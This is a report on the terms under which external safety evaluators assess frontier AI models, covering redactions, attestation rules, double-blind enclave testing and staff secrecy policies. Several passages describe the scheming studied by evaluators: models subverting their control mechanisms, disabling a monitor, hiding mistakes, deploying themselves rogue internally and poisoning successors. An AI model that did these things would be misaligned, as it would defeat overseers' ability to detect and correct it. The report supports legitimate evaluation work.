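| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A report over which it has editorial control | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| METR | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | The first assessment covers a single training run |
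| Goodfire | Unconfirmed | Findings as the work progresses | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; redaction terms unconfirmed |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols that apply across the programme, including "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling the owner about a flaw and giving them time to fix it before publishing. If OpenAI uses the term the same way, assessors would have to withhold some findings for a time. A delay with a fixed end is much less restrictive than a veto, but the length of OpenAI's periods is unconfirmed.

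METR's first assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints and examine monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

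In June, OpenAI had to approve what METR wrote, but it is unconfirmed whether that requirement still applies. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and at Anthropic it can publish without the company's approval. If METR still needs OpenAI's consent, its silence about a problem at OpenAI would be harder to interpret than its silence about one at Anthropic.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. The blogger Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's findings may well be useful to OpenAI, but a commitment to publish findings along the way does not oblige Goodfire to publish any particular one. Its publications are therefore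 unlikely to provide an overall judgment of OpenAI.

### What Apollo may publish

Apollo studies "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. A team of six will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment and control mechanisms or those of their successors. One of its two reports will examine whether training encourages this. The other will cover evaluations, the models' use inside OpenAI, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable.

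Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential a term that lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". Apollo can tell readers how secrecy has affected the report, but the term does not let it reveal the secrets themselves. METR and Redwood could not fully explain the effects of secrecy after the summer pilot.

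Apollo set out its redaction terms in a thread that Zvi quotes. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Suppose Apollo discovers from confidential training records that OpenAI accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the description of the reward system because a competitor might copy it, but it could not ask Apollo to drop the finding merely because it is embarrassing. Apollo could then publish its conclusion and tell readers that it could not show them the main evidence.

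The rule limits why OpenAI can redact material more than what it can redact. Most unfavourable findings from inside a company will rest on something confidential, so OpenAI will usually have an acceptable reason to redact them, and outsiders cannot tell whether that is the real reason. Even so, the rule gives Apollo grounds to object in private, which a Supplier under the 2025 excerpts does not have.

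Apollo and Transluce both write that OpenAI may "request" redactions, so it is unclear whether they can refuse. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, says Apollo is free to publish independent conclusions but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes. This suggests that OpenAI makes the final decision about evidence, though a second-hand summary is a poor basis for interpreting a contract.

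OpenAI has some reason to be careful with Apollo in particular. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, Apollo is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and offers a tool called Watcher for monitoring AI coding agents. During the pilot, Apollo will see OpenAI's own monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. A developer could reasonably insist that Apollo not use what it learns there in Watcher. That concern justifies limiting how Apollo uses the information, and perhaps redacting some technical detail, but it has little bearing on whether Apollo can report that the monitoring failed.

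#### The attestation rule

A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can publish information based on them only if OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning the company confirms it on the record, or if Apollo can establish it independently.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a model had been disabling one of its monitors for weeks before anyone noticed. Apollo would look for proof in the logs and training records it can access. If it found any, it could report the incident from those records, subject to redaction. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer had told it.

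There is a decent argument for the rule. Employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and an engineer may know only one part of a large system, so a statement that OpenAI has checked and endorsed is better evidence than a casual remark. The rule also makes it easier for OpenAI to let its staff speak informally, since a careless sentence won't appear in a public report.

OpenAI has considerable control over both ways of getting the information published. It decides whether to attest, and it sets the limits of the access through which Apollo might find independent proof. UA.News reports that this access covers only agreed claims, specific models and specific periods, and that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. If the engineer's story concerned a model outside those limits, Apollo would probably have to rely on an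 attestation.

According to the same summary, OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data merely because it could be unfavourable. Whether that promise covers attestations is unconfirmed. If it does not, OpenAI could refuse to confirm an accurate but damaging statement without breaking the agreement. Apollo's right to report the refusal would then be the main safeguard, and its value would depend on how specific Apollo could be. Readers would learn much less from "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about monitoring" than from a description of what OpenAI declined to confirm.

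Apollo appears to have made early use of its right to discuss its conditions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports that Apollo accused OpenAI of narrowing the pilot. It quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is accurate, Apollo may be unable to answer some of the questions it set out to answer. The article does not say where Meinke made the remark or include a response from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of what happened. It does suggest that Apollo could complain publicly while the work was still under way.

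### Transluce and models that never ship

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, which OpenAI runs on its models after their main training. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the clearest public account of any of the November agreements.

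Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI sees the report before release and may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell the public if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also publish its requests for additional access and whether OpenAI agreed to them.

The most unusual limit is on internal-only models, which OpenAI uses itself and has not released. Transluce will have access to at least one, but says the agreement "prevents us from publishing results related to internal-only models".

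It is unclear whether Transluce could publish its results on an internal model that OpenAI later releases. Suppose Transluce tests a model in December and OpenAI releases it in February. If the restriction depends on the model's status when Transluce publishes, it works like a release trigger, and Transluce could include the December results in a March report. If it depends on the model's status at the time of the test, the results stay secret and Transluce would have to run new tests on the released version. Transluce's statement that its public information will relate to "assessments conducted on released models" fits the stricter reading slightly better, but a blog post may not follow the contract's wording closely.

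If OpenAI never releases the model, the results stay confidential on either reading, and OpenAI alone decides whether to release it. Transluce mentions no fixed term, such as two years, after which the restriction would end. Unless the contract has one or OpenAI gives permission, the results could stay confidential permanently.

A release trigger could also bias what the public learns. Suppose that OpenAI has two internal models, and Transluce finds that the company's tests detect deception well in one and badly in the other. OpenAI might in good faith release the first and shelve the second, since a serious safety problem is a good reason not to release a model. Under a release trigger, the reassuring results could then become public while the alarming ones stayed secret.

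Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise while its developer is using it internally, often long before release. Its examples are a model that starts a rogue deployment inside the company and one that tries to poison its successor. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests were missing warning signs in such a model, it could not publish the result.

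Transluce may be able to get around part of the problem. If a test misses deception in an internal model, it may also miss deception in a released model, and Transluce could use the released model to demonstrate the flaw. This will not work if only the more capable internal model deceives well enough to expose the flaw.

Under the agreement, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and the committee, or to the committee directly if that is insufficient. This arrangement is better than sending a private report only to the people whose work it criticises. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance structure, and Transluce does not say that the committee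 can order publication.

Other evaluators have been able to say more about unreleased models. METR's November report on Anthropic discussed three of them under codenames. Apollo plans to report on subversion during internal use at OpenAI, so it presumably has more freedom on this point than Transluce, although OpenAI might require it to leave out the results for a particular model. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. Whether the restriction on internal-only models will continue is unconfirmed.

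### Employee-like access and OpenAI's reply

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics argued that the November agreements fell well short of this. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the most detailed objection in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI must approve which employees Apollo may speak with. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

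These limits on access make the attestation rule harder to satisfy. Employees' Slack messages could show what they knew about an incident and when, so Apollo might have been able to use them to confirm something it had heard in conversation. Without them, Apollo has fewer ways to confirm facts independently and will need OpenAI's cooperation more often. An employee who wants to report a problem discreetly also faces a difficult choice if Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing it.

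Mother Jones, which disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and had the final say over much of what they investigated. Zvi welcomed the programme but complained that none of the four assignments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Nathan Calvin also welcomed the programme while criticising its scope, and considered the collaborations reasonable if OpenAI treated them as a first step.

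OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, wrote on X that assessors would have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for assessing key safety claims.

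The reply is a reasonable defence of starting with pilots. Apollo will see training data and unreleased models that few outsiders have been able to examine, and an evaluator does not need every employee's messages to test a particular claim. But the reply does not reconcile the agreements with Altman's promise. OpenAI had to work out the details itself because there was no industry standard, but Altman had already said roughly how much access evaluators should get. The process for obtaining statements also lets OpenAI decide whether to make one.

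### The dismissals

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the agreements. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. They said the new structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to, and that the company was retreating from Altman's commitment.

According to Zvi, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He does not say what they shared or with whom, and he leaves open whether OpenAI was justified.

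Mikita Balesni, one of the three, wrote that in the week he left, he saw external auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access to safety information. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and by his account nobody had a good answer. He left around the time of this disagreement over how open OpenAI should be with evaluators, but the timing does not show that the disagreement caused his departure.

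The accounts may be compatible. An employee could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and the company could enforce the rule more readily because it disliked the help. To judge whether dismissal was fair, outsiders would need to know what information the researchers shared and what they had permission to share.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from speaking to assessors. An engineer on Apollo's approved list may not be sure where a helpful answer ends and inappropriate sharing begins. If Apollo then asks OpenAI to attest to something the engineer said, the request could reveal who said it, especially if few approved employees knew about the matter. Apollo could avoid this by not asking, but it would then have to leave the information out of its report unless it could prove the point independently.

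## Secrecy owed to the evaluator: the double-blind test of a Gemini model

External evaluators promise developers extensive secrecy, but developers have published little about what they promise in return. OpenAI's Supplier excerpts, for instance, bind only the evaluator. Yet when an evaluator tests a model through a developer's API, its valuable test questions reach the developer's computers in plain text. In the summer of 2026, Google and several partners tried a technical solution. Two evaluators tested a Gemini model inside a sealed computing environment designed to hide the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

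### What an evaluator needs to protect

Test questions lose their value once a model has trained on them, which can happen by accident. A developer might store an evaluator's prompts in a routine log and later add the log to a new model's training data without noticing what it contains. In *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the Gemini test, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite one study that, on their reading, found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. They cite another that found scores rise with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model.

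Test sets on subjects such as cybersecurity can also contain harmful information, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. The marking guide may be more harmful than the questions because it contains the right answers.

Evaluators who can't protect their questions sometimes hold back their best ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully private one, partly because the model was available only through OpenAI's API.

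Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. P_M is the information the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the developer. P_E is the information the evaluator wants to keep from the developer, and R_M is what the developer requires from the evaluator. A "mutual privacy problem" exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty, meaning each party needs something the other wants to hide. For example, an evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer prefers not to share, while the developer needs to see the prompts that defeated its safeguards to fix them.

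### Promises on paper

The simplest protection is a developer's promise not to keep the evaluator's prompts. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, UK AISI said that evaluators must be able to protect their tests, "for example, through non-logging guarantees". It also wanted to work out with companies how much to share, so that the companies could trust its results and fix problems without learning its full methodology.

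Developers differ in how firmly they promise not to retain evaluators' data. In the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 index, OpenAI offers zero data retention only "if technically feasible", and METR did not have it for all of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation. Anthropic states without that condition that external evaluations use zero-data-retention settings. xAI, Z.ai and Google DeepMind report that they neither log nor retain prompts and answers.

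Not logging test runs does little to protect an evaluator that has to hand over its material anyway, as Google DeepMind's outside testers did with their raw data and evaluation materials. The EU's code of practice gives evaluators more control because its signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluator's express permission.

A promise not to train on test material, such as the one OpenAI made verbally about the FrontierMath problems it held, is weaker than a promise not to keep the material, because the developer's staff can still read the questions and steer a model's training towards similar ones. A mutual NDA can cover more by barring the developer from sharing the questions or using them for anything but the evaluation.

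An evaluator has few ways to check that a developer has kept these promises. It could negotiate a right to inspect the developer's storage settings or send in an auditor, but the index mentions no such right. It could also look for signs of training in the developer's next model. For example, it could write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the model does suspiciously better on the old ones, or plant a unique string of nonsense in the test files and see whether a later model can complete it. Both methods can detect training only after it has happened, and neither would detect a developer that stored the questions but never trained on them.

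*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the Gemini test, says that zero-logging and contractual safeguards "have long kept external test prompts confidential". In the technical report, Messing and co-authors accept that these measures have worked but warn that they depend on trust and that prompts could still leak into training by accident.

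### Who held what

Google announced the test on 27 August 2026. It consisted of two separate evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that had been generally available for a year.

The first evaluator was AVERI, the non-profit institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*. It used prompts that no model had processed, from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MLCommons had placed the prompts' suppliers under strict nondisclosure terms and had not shared the prompts widely even within its own working groups. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other evaluation, using private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

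The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software the parties used to submit and approve their material. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

| Party | What it contributed | What the design hid from it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The model's weights, the code that runs it, and the cloud computers | The evaluators' prompts and the model's responses |
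| AVERI | MLCommons' reserve prompts, and staff who decrypted and graded the responses | The weights and some of Google's code |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts | The weights |

### How the enclave worked

A secure enclave is a computing environment that encrypts everything it holds in memory with a temporary key that stays inside the chip, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read the contents. The chip also signs a "hash", a short digital fingerprint of the software it is running, using a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Anyone about to send data to the enclave can check that this fingerprint matches the software they expect, which is known as attestation.

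These features protect one customer from a dishonest cloud company, but a double-blind test has two customers who also keep secrets from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the extra step with the "millionaires' problem", in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that takes both balances, outputs only who has more, and then deletes everything. Each checks the enclave's fingerprint to confirm it is running this program and then uploads a balance.

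Testing an AI model is harder because the program itself contains secrets. Google doesn't want to reveal all the code that runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades the answers. Trask and colleagues therefore let each party redact parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. These functions perform basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and cannot send data out of the enclave. An evaluator can then approve code it cannot fully read, because the hidden parts cannot leak its prompts.

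The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the benchmark to develop against.
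5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with any redactions.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, along with proof that the redacted parts use only approved functions, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party or parties they chose when they submitted the code.

The enclave then shuts down. The authors put the cost in computing performance at less than 5%, citing NVIDIA's measurements of the chip.

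### Where the evaluators still had to trust Google

The technical report discloses several ways the Gemini test fell short of this design. Rewriting Flash-Lite to run entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering for a pilot, so some of Google's proprietary code went into the enclave without anyone being able to inspect it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but it lacked the proof that was meant to replace reading that code.

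The fingerprint check was also incomplete. Ideally, an outsider could rebuild all the deployment-specific software from its public source and get the same fingerprint, which would prove that the enclave is running that source and nothing else. The enclave's operating system is open source, and an external party has validated its build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce it exactly. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

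These gaps matter more because Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to see inside, but here the cloud provider was the company from which the evaluators were hiding their prompts. There is no sign that Google tried to read them, and doing so would have been a serious deception with little to gain from a pilot. Still, the evaluators were much better protected against an accidental leak than against a determined attempt by Google.

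An earlier trial separated these roles better but had nothing secret to protect. In 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI used OpenMined's software in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with Microsoft and NVIDIA providing the attestation. The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, report that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of transfer and computing. The design hid the weights and the dataset, but the researcher running the test could see GPT-2's architecture. Anthropic could also read UK AISI's evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025). The Gemini test improved on this trial because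 both parties brought material they wanted to keep secret.

The method is less certain to work for the largest models, which evaluators most want to test. Flash-Lite fitted on a single chip, but the largest models need many chips working together. According to the account of the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model.

### What remains for the contract

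If the remaining gaps close, an enclave could replace several promises that evaluators now take on trust. A developer that never receives the prompts cannot log or train on them, and evaluators have no weights to leak or return. Evaluators also learn less about the developer's technology than they would from internal documents, which weakens one argument for giving the developer a broad right to approve what evaluators publish.

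The parties choose who receives the enclave's output, but only a contract or a law determines what an evaluator may do with output it has received, including whether and when it may publish the results. In the Gemini test, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the responses from its run. It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI took no payment for the work. No safety score for the model became public, and it is unconfirmed whether an agreement prevented AVERI from publishing one or the partners regarded the exercise only as a test of the method.

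The confidential report also shows why hiding prompts during a test solves only part of the problem. If an evaluator finds that certain questions produce dangerous answers, the developer may need examples to fix the model, but the more detail the evaluator gives, the more it reveals about its test. The parties still have to agree on how much to disclose and what the developer may do with it, so a promise not to train on the examples remains useful even if the prompts stayed completely hidden during the test.

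Developers can also block a test, because the enclave runs only code that both parties have approved. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's deployments up to that point, model owners could approve or deny every research question. They argue that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer conclusive reasons for companies to refuse access, but that laws may be needed where companies refuse anyway. Checking the enclave's software also does not by itself establish that the weights inside are the ones the developer serves to customers. Beers and Toner list protection against swapped weights as a possible future feature.

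An NDA for a pre-release test would also have to cover information that never enters the enclave, such as the model's existence and its release date. Flash-Lite was already public, so the pilot did not raise this problem. An enclave would help embedded evaluators even less, because much of their work is reading internal records and talking to staff.

Even this test required legal work. Trask and colleagues report that the main bottleneck is now the effort that "legal agreements and code review" require, not computing. The agreements are unpublished, so the public knows far more about how the chip protected AVERI's prompts than about what AVERI was free to say afterwards.

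## How the duty of secrecy reaches individual staff

An enclave can hide a model's weights from an evaluator's staff, but the staff still know which developer they are working with and usually how its model performed. Most often, the evaluating organisation signs an NDA with the developer and then has to bind its own employees to keep this information secret. Some testers sign an NDA with the developer themselves, as bug bounty hunters do.

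Whether the organisation or the individual signed the agreement matters most after a leak. If an organisation's employee talks to a journalist, the developer would normally claim breach of contract against the organisation, which could then discipline the employee. A bounty hunter who talks has broken her own contract and has no employer to share the consequences. Trade secret law reduces this difference, because in many countries the owner of a secret can sue the person who leaked it, whether or not that person signed anything.

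### What an organisation promises for its staff

The Supplier text that OpenAI published in 2025 requires the evaluator to protect confidential information, including by "implementing and enforcing procedures" against unauthorised disclosure. It leaves the choice of procedures to the evaluator and does not mention a separate agreement with each employee. The exclusion for public information applies only if neither the evaluator nor its representatives and agents were at fault for the disclosure. If an employee leaked a model's score, the evaluator could therefore not publish the score on the grounds that it was already public. The Researcher excerpt has a similar rule and explicitly names employees and consultants.

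OpenAI has much more detailed rules for the staff of firms that provide professional services to it or on its behalf. Under OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, updated in June 2026, a firm must name everyone on the job at least 15 days before the job starts and report any change within 24 hours. Each person must sign a confidentiality agreement or be bound by another written duty of secrecy. The firm must also verify their identities and check their criminal records.

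These rules never mention safety evaluators, and much of the text concerns work for OpenAI's customers. They define "Subcontractor" as the "Supplier" in the underlying agreement, and two of the published contract excerpts use the same term for the evaluator. A paid evaluator might therefore fall under the rules, but the shared term is weak evidence because companies call many kinds of vendors suppliers.

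### METR's codenames and confidentiality levels

METR has published an outline of its procedures, accurate as of 17 February 2026. Its policy sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within METR. The levels cover information about METR's funding, policy work and relationships with developers, as well as its access to models. METR most strictly limits information about non-public models, including what they can do, when METR is testing them and who built them. More of its staff can see METR's own methods and test tasks, and it eventually publishes much of this work.

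When a developer gives METR a model checkpoint, METR generates an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use that name in every message, document and conversation, even when both speakers know which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on the evaluation can prompt the model or read its answers, and they work on a secret copy of METR's software that their colleagues cannot open. The names of channels and documents start with their confidentiality level so that staff don't have to remember it.

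When two people who both know the real name still use a codename, they don't have to decide several times a day whether it is safe to drop it, though the practice may look excessive. The silo has a more serious drawback, because colleagues outside the evaluation can't read the model's answers and so fewer people can notice that the team has misinterpreted them.

New METR employees get one-to-one training in which they practise answering sensitive questions from a trainer. METR also gives them standard responses. When someone lets confidential information slip, or nearly does, METR logs and reviews the incident. It encourages staff to flag possible lapses in a dedicated channel.

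### Why staff may not deny having access

METR's warning against confirming a lack of access applies even when the denial would be true. A journalist could ask the same METR researcher every month about access to a developer's next model. If the researcher says no in January and February and declines to comment in March, the journalist can guess that METR now has access. Denials can also reveal a developer by elimination. If people already suspect that METR is testing an unreleased model from one of four developers, an employee who rules out three of them has identified the fourth.

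Employees are safest giving the same answer whatever the truth is, which is hard to do casually and is presumably why METR rehearses it. But the public might want to know if a developer is about to release a powerful model that METR has never seen. Under the rule, a METR employee who is asked about the model cannot say so, and outsiders have to wait for an official statement to find out.

Other easy mistakes on METR's list involve no conversation. Screens outside meeting rooms display the names of calendar events, so a visitor could read that METR is about to discuss a particular developer's checkpoint. The list also includes forecasting on public prediction markets, where people bet on or estimate the chance of events such as a company releasing a new model by June. An employee who has tested that model and sharply raises her estimate gives other users a hint, even if she writes nothing.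 If the market uses real money, she may also profit from the developer's secret.

METR's warning applies to topics "we may have inside knowledge of". If "we" means METR as a whole, the warning also affects employees outside the silo. They do not know which models their colleagues are testing, so they could comply only by avoiding most questions about developers' forthcoming models. However, METR published this list as a paraphrase, and the internal wording may be narrower.

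### Limits on what METR's staff say about developers

Most of the policy protects particular facts, but a section on commenting about AI developers also restricts how staff express opinions. Staff may not comment on a developer based on non-public information, and must support any comment with public information alone. This is a natural extension of an NDA, but METR also asks staff not to make "overall / blanket statements" about developers outside official communications, which covers even judgements that reveal no secret.

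Under METR's examples, an employee may say that a developer's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one developer's model better than another's at general autonomous tasks. She should avoid saying that a developer has nothing close to a certain level of capability, or that no developer has a model that can nearly do a certain task.

There is a good secrecy argument for this, though METR does not state it. When someone from METR remarks that no developer is close to automating a job, listeners know that she may have tested unreleased models, so they will take the remark as information about those models too, even if she based it entirely on public evidence. And if METR's staff made such remarks freely, they would have to stop whenever an unreleased model proved them wrong, and people would notice that they had stopped.

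The drawback of this rule is that individual staff can make only specific points in public. Overall judgements, such as which developer is furthest ahead or least careful, have to come from METR as an organisation, and METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected how it wrote its pilot report. The rule is still much milder than a non-disparagement clause, because it allows pointed criticism if the critic is specific and can cite public evidence.

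METR presents its restriction on sweeping remarks as its own policy and does not attribute it to a contract with any developer. None of OpenAI's published excerpts contains a comparable restriction. An employee who made such a remark would therefore answer to METR. The developer would probably have a contractual complaint only if the remark also revealed something confidential.

### Apollo's norms

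Apollo Research publishes less about how its staff should behave in conversation. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. Each new project starts at the strictest level of privacy, and relaxing it requires justification. METR's outline does not mention a similar default.

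An earlier Apollo Research policy, from July 2023, had three access levels, which the director normally assigned. Public information was open to anyone, private information to all employees, and secret information only to selected people. Apollo also wrote at the time that an NDA should cover every party to a collaboration, and described software that would show its researchers "model 1" in place of the developer's name.

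Apollo planned to withhold the developer's name even from the researchers testing the model. This was stricter than METR's codenames, which hide a model's identity from colleagues but not from its testers. A researcher who doesn't know the developer's name cannot accidentally reveal it, but she might guess it, since models often identify their developer when asked. The method also cannot work for the six people Apollo is placing inside OpenAI. The 2025 norms do not mention it, so it is unconfirmed whether Apollo still uses it.

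The 2025 norms contain no rule about commenting on developers. They commit Apollo to communicating its findings "truthfully, directly, and accurately" to governments, industry and the public, but leave open whether an employee may give a personal view of a company. Unlike METR's outline, they include a rule that Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. The rule is mainly meant to prevent bias, but it also removes the temptation to sell shares in a developer after a disappointing test, which an evaluator could do without telling anyone why.

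### People who sign for themselves

OpenAI's bounties on biological risks are the best-documented case of individuals signing NDAs directly. In the round that opened in April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get GPT-5.5 to answer all five biosafety questions. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) places participants' prompts, answers, findings and communications under NDA and gives no end date. OpenAI's earlier *Bio bug bounty* (July 2025) and *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (August 2025) place the same four items under NDA.

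Tying the end of secrecy to the model's release would not have helped testers in the GPT-5 round, because the model was already public when testing began on 16 September 2025. The NDA required them to keep secret what they did and found in the programme, whether or not the model was public.

OpenAI has a strong reason to keep a working prompt secret, since it could help someone obtain instructions for a biological weapon. But "findings" is a much broader term. It would cover a participant's discovery that the safeguards withstood weeks of attempts, and the bare fact that they failed in May and OpenAI fixed them in June. Neither would help an attacker much. "Communications" is also broad and might include the email accepting someone into the programme. Anthropic at least lets its bounty hunters disclose that they take part.

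In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Accepted applicants still sign an NDA, but the announcement does not state what it covers or how long it lasts. Applicants from the GPT-5.5 round did not need to reapply to test GPT-5.6, and it is unconfirmed whether they signed a new NDA or the old one extended to the new model. The NDA's duration matters more in a programme without an end date, because a participant could spend years collecting findings about successive models without knowing when she may discuss the oldest ones.

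In December 2024, OpenAI attached very different published terms to an early-access programme for safety researchers. The programme offered forthcoming models, including o3-mini, and OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* encouraged researchers to build new tests or controlled demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allow researchers to use the access only for safety research and forbid them to share it or to train other models on the outputs. These terms contain no clause on confidentiality or publication, but OpenAI's general Business Terms also governed the access and may have imposed a duty of secrecy on researchers.

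The early-access terms are more explicit about information passing from researchers to OpenAI. OpenAI reserved the right to review researchers' prompts and the models' answers to enforce the terms, and to use any feedback "without restriction". The terms therefore included no promise that OpenAI would keep a researcher's private test questions secret.

Individual NDAs can be much narrower than those for the biology bounties. The ones that FrontierMath's mathematicians signed reportedly covered only the problems.

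### Work for rival developers

An evaluator can harm a developer without disclosing anything to the public. Someone who learns which training methods failed at one company could, perhaps unintentionally, save a competitor months of work with a few words of advice. According to one unnamed person cited by Reuters, the precautions under discussion in October 2026 included having the developer's employees observe evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Neither precaution has been confirmed as a term of a signed agreement.

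Observing evaluators makes it harder for them to copy documents. It also shows the developer which records they are reading, and therefore what they suspect, before they have reached any conclusion. Employees may speak less openly to evaluators when a colleague is in the room. OpenAI already has to approve which of its employees Apollo's team may speak to.

A ban on simultaneous work could apply to individual staff or to whole organisations, and the Reuters account is consistent with either. METR started working inside Anthropic in October and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November, so neither company appears to have insisted on a ban that covered all of METR. A ban on individuals is still possible if METR used separate teams. Whether anyone at METR works on both assessments is unconfirmed.

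Under OpenAI's rules for professional services, people on a firm's staffing plan may not "simultaneously support another AI lab with similar Services" without OpenAI's written approval. The firm can still serve several developers if it has enough people. The restriction would barely affect a large consultancy, but it might constrain a specialist evaluator. Apollo Research lists fewer than 30 technical staff on its website. If the rule applied to its OpenAI pilot and the six embedded people all came from that group, it would keep at least a fifth of the group from doing similar work for other AI labs for four months.

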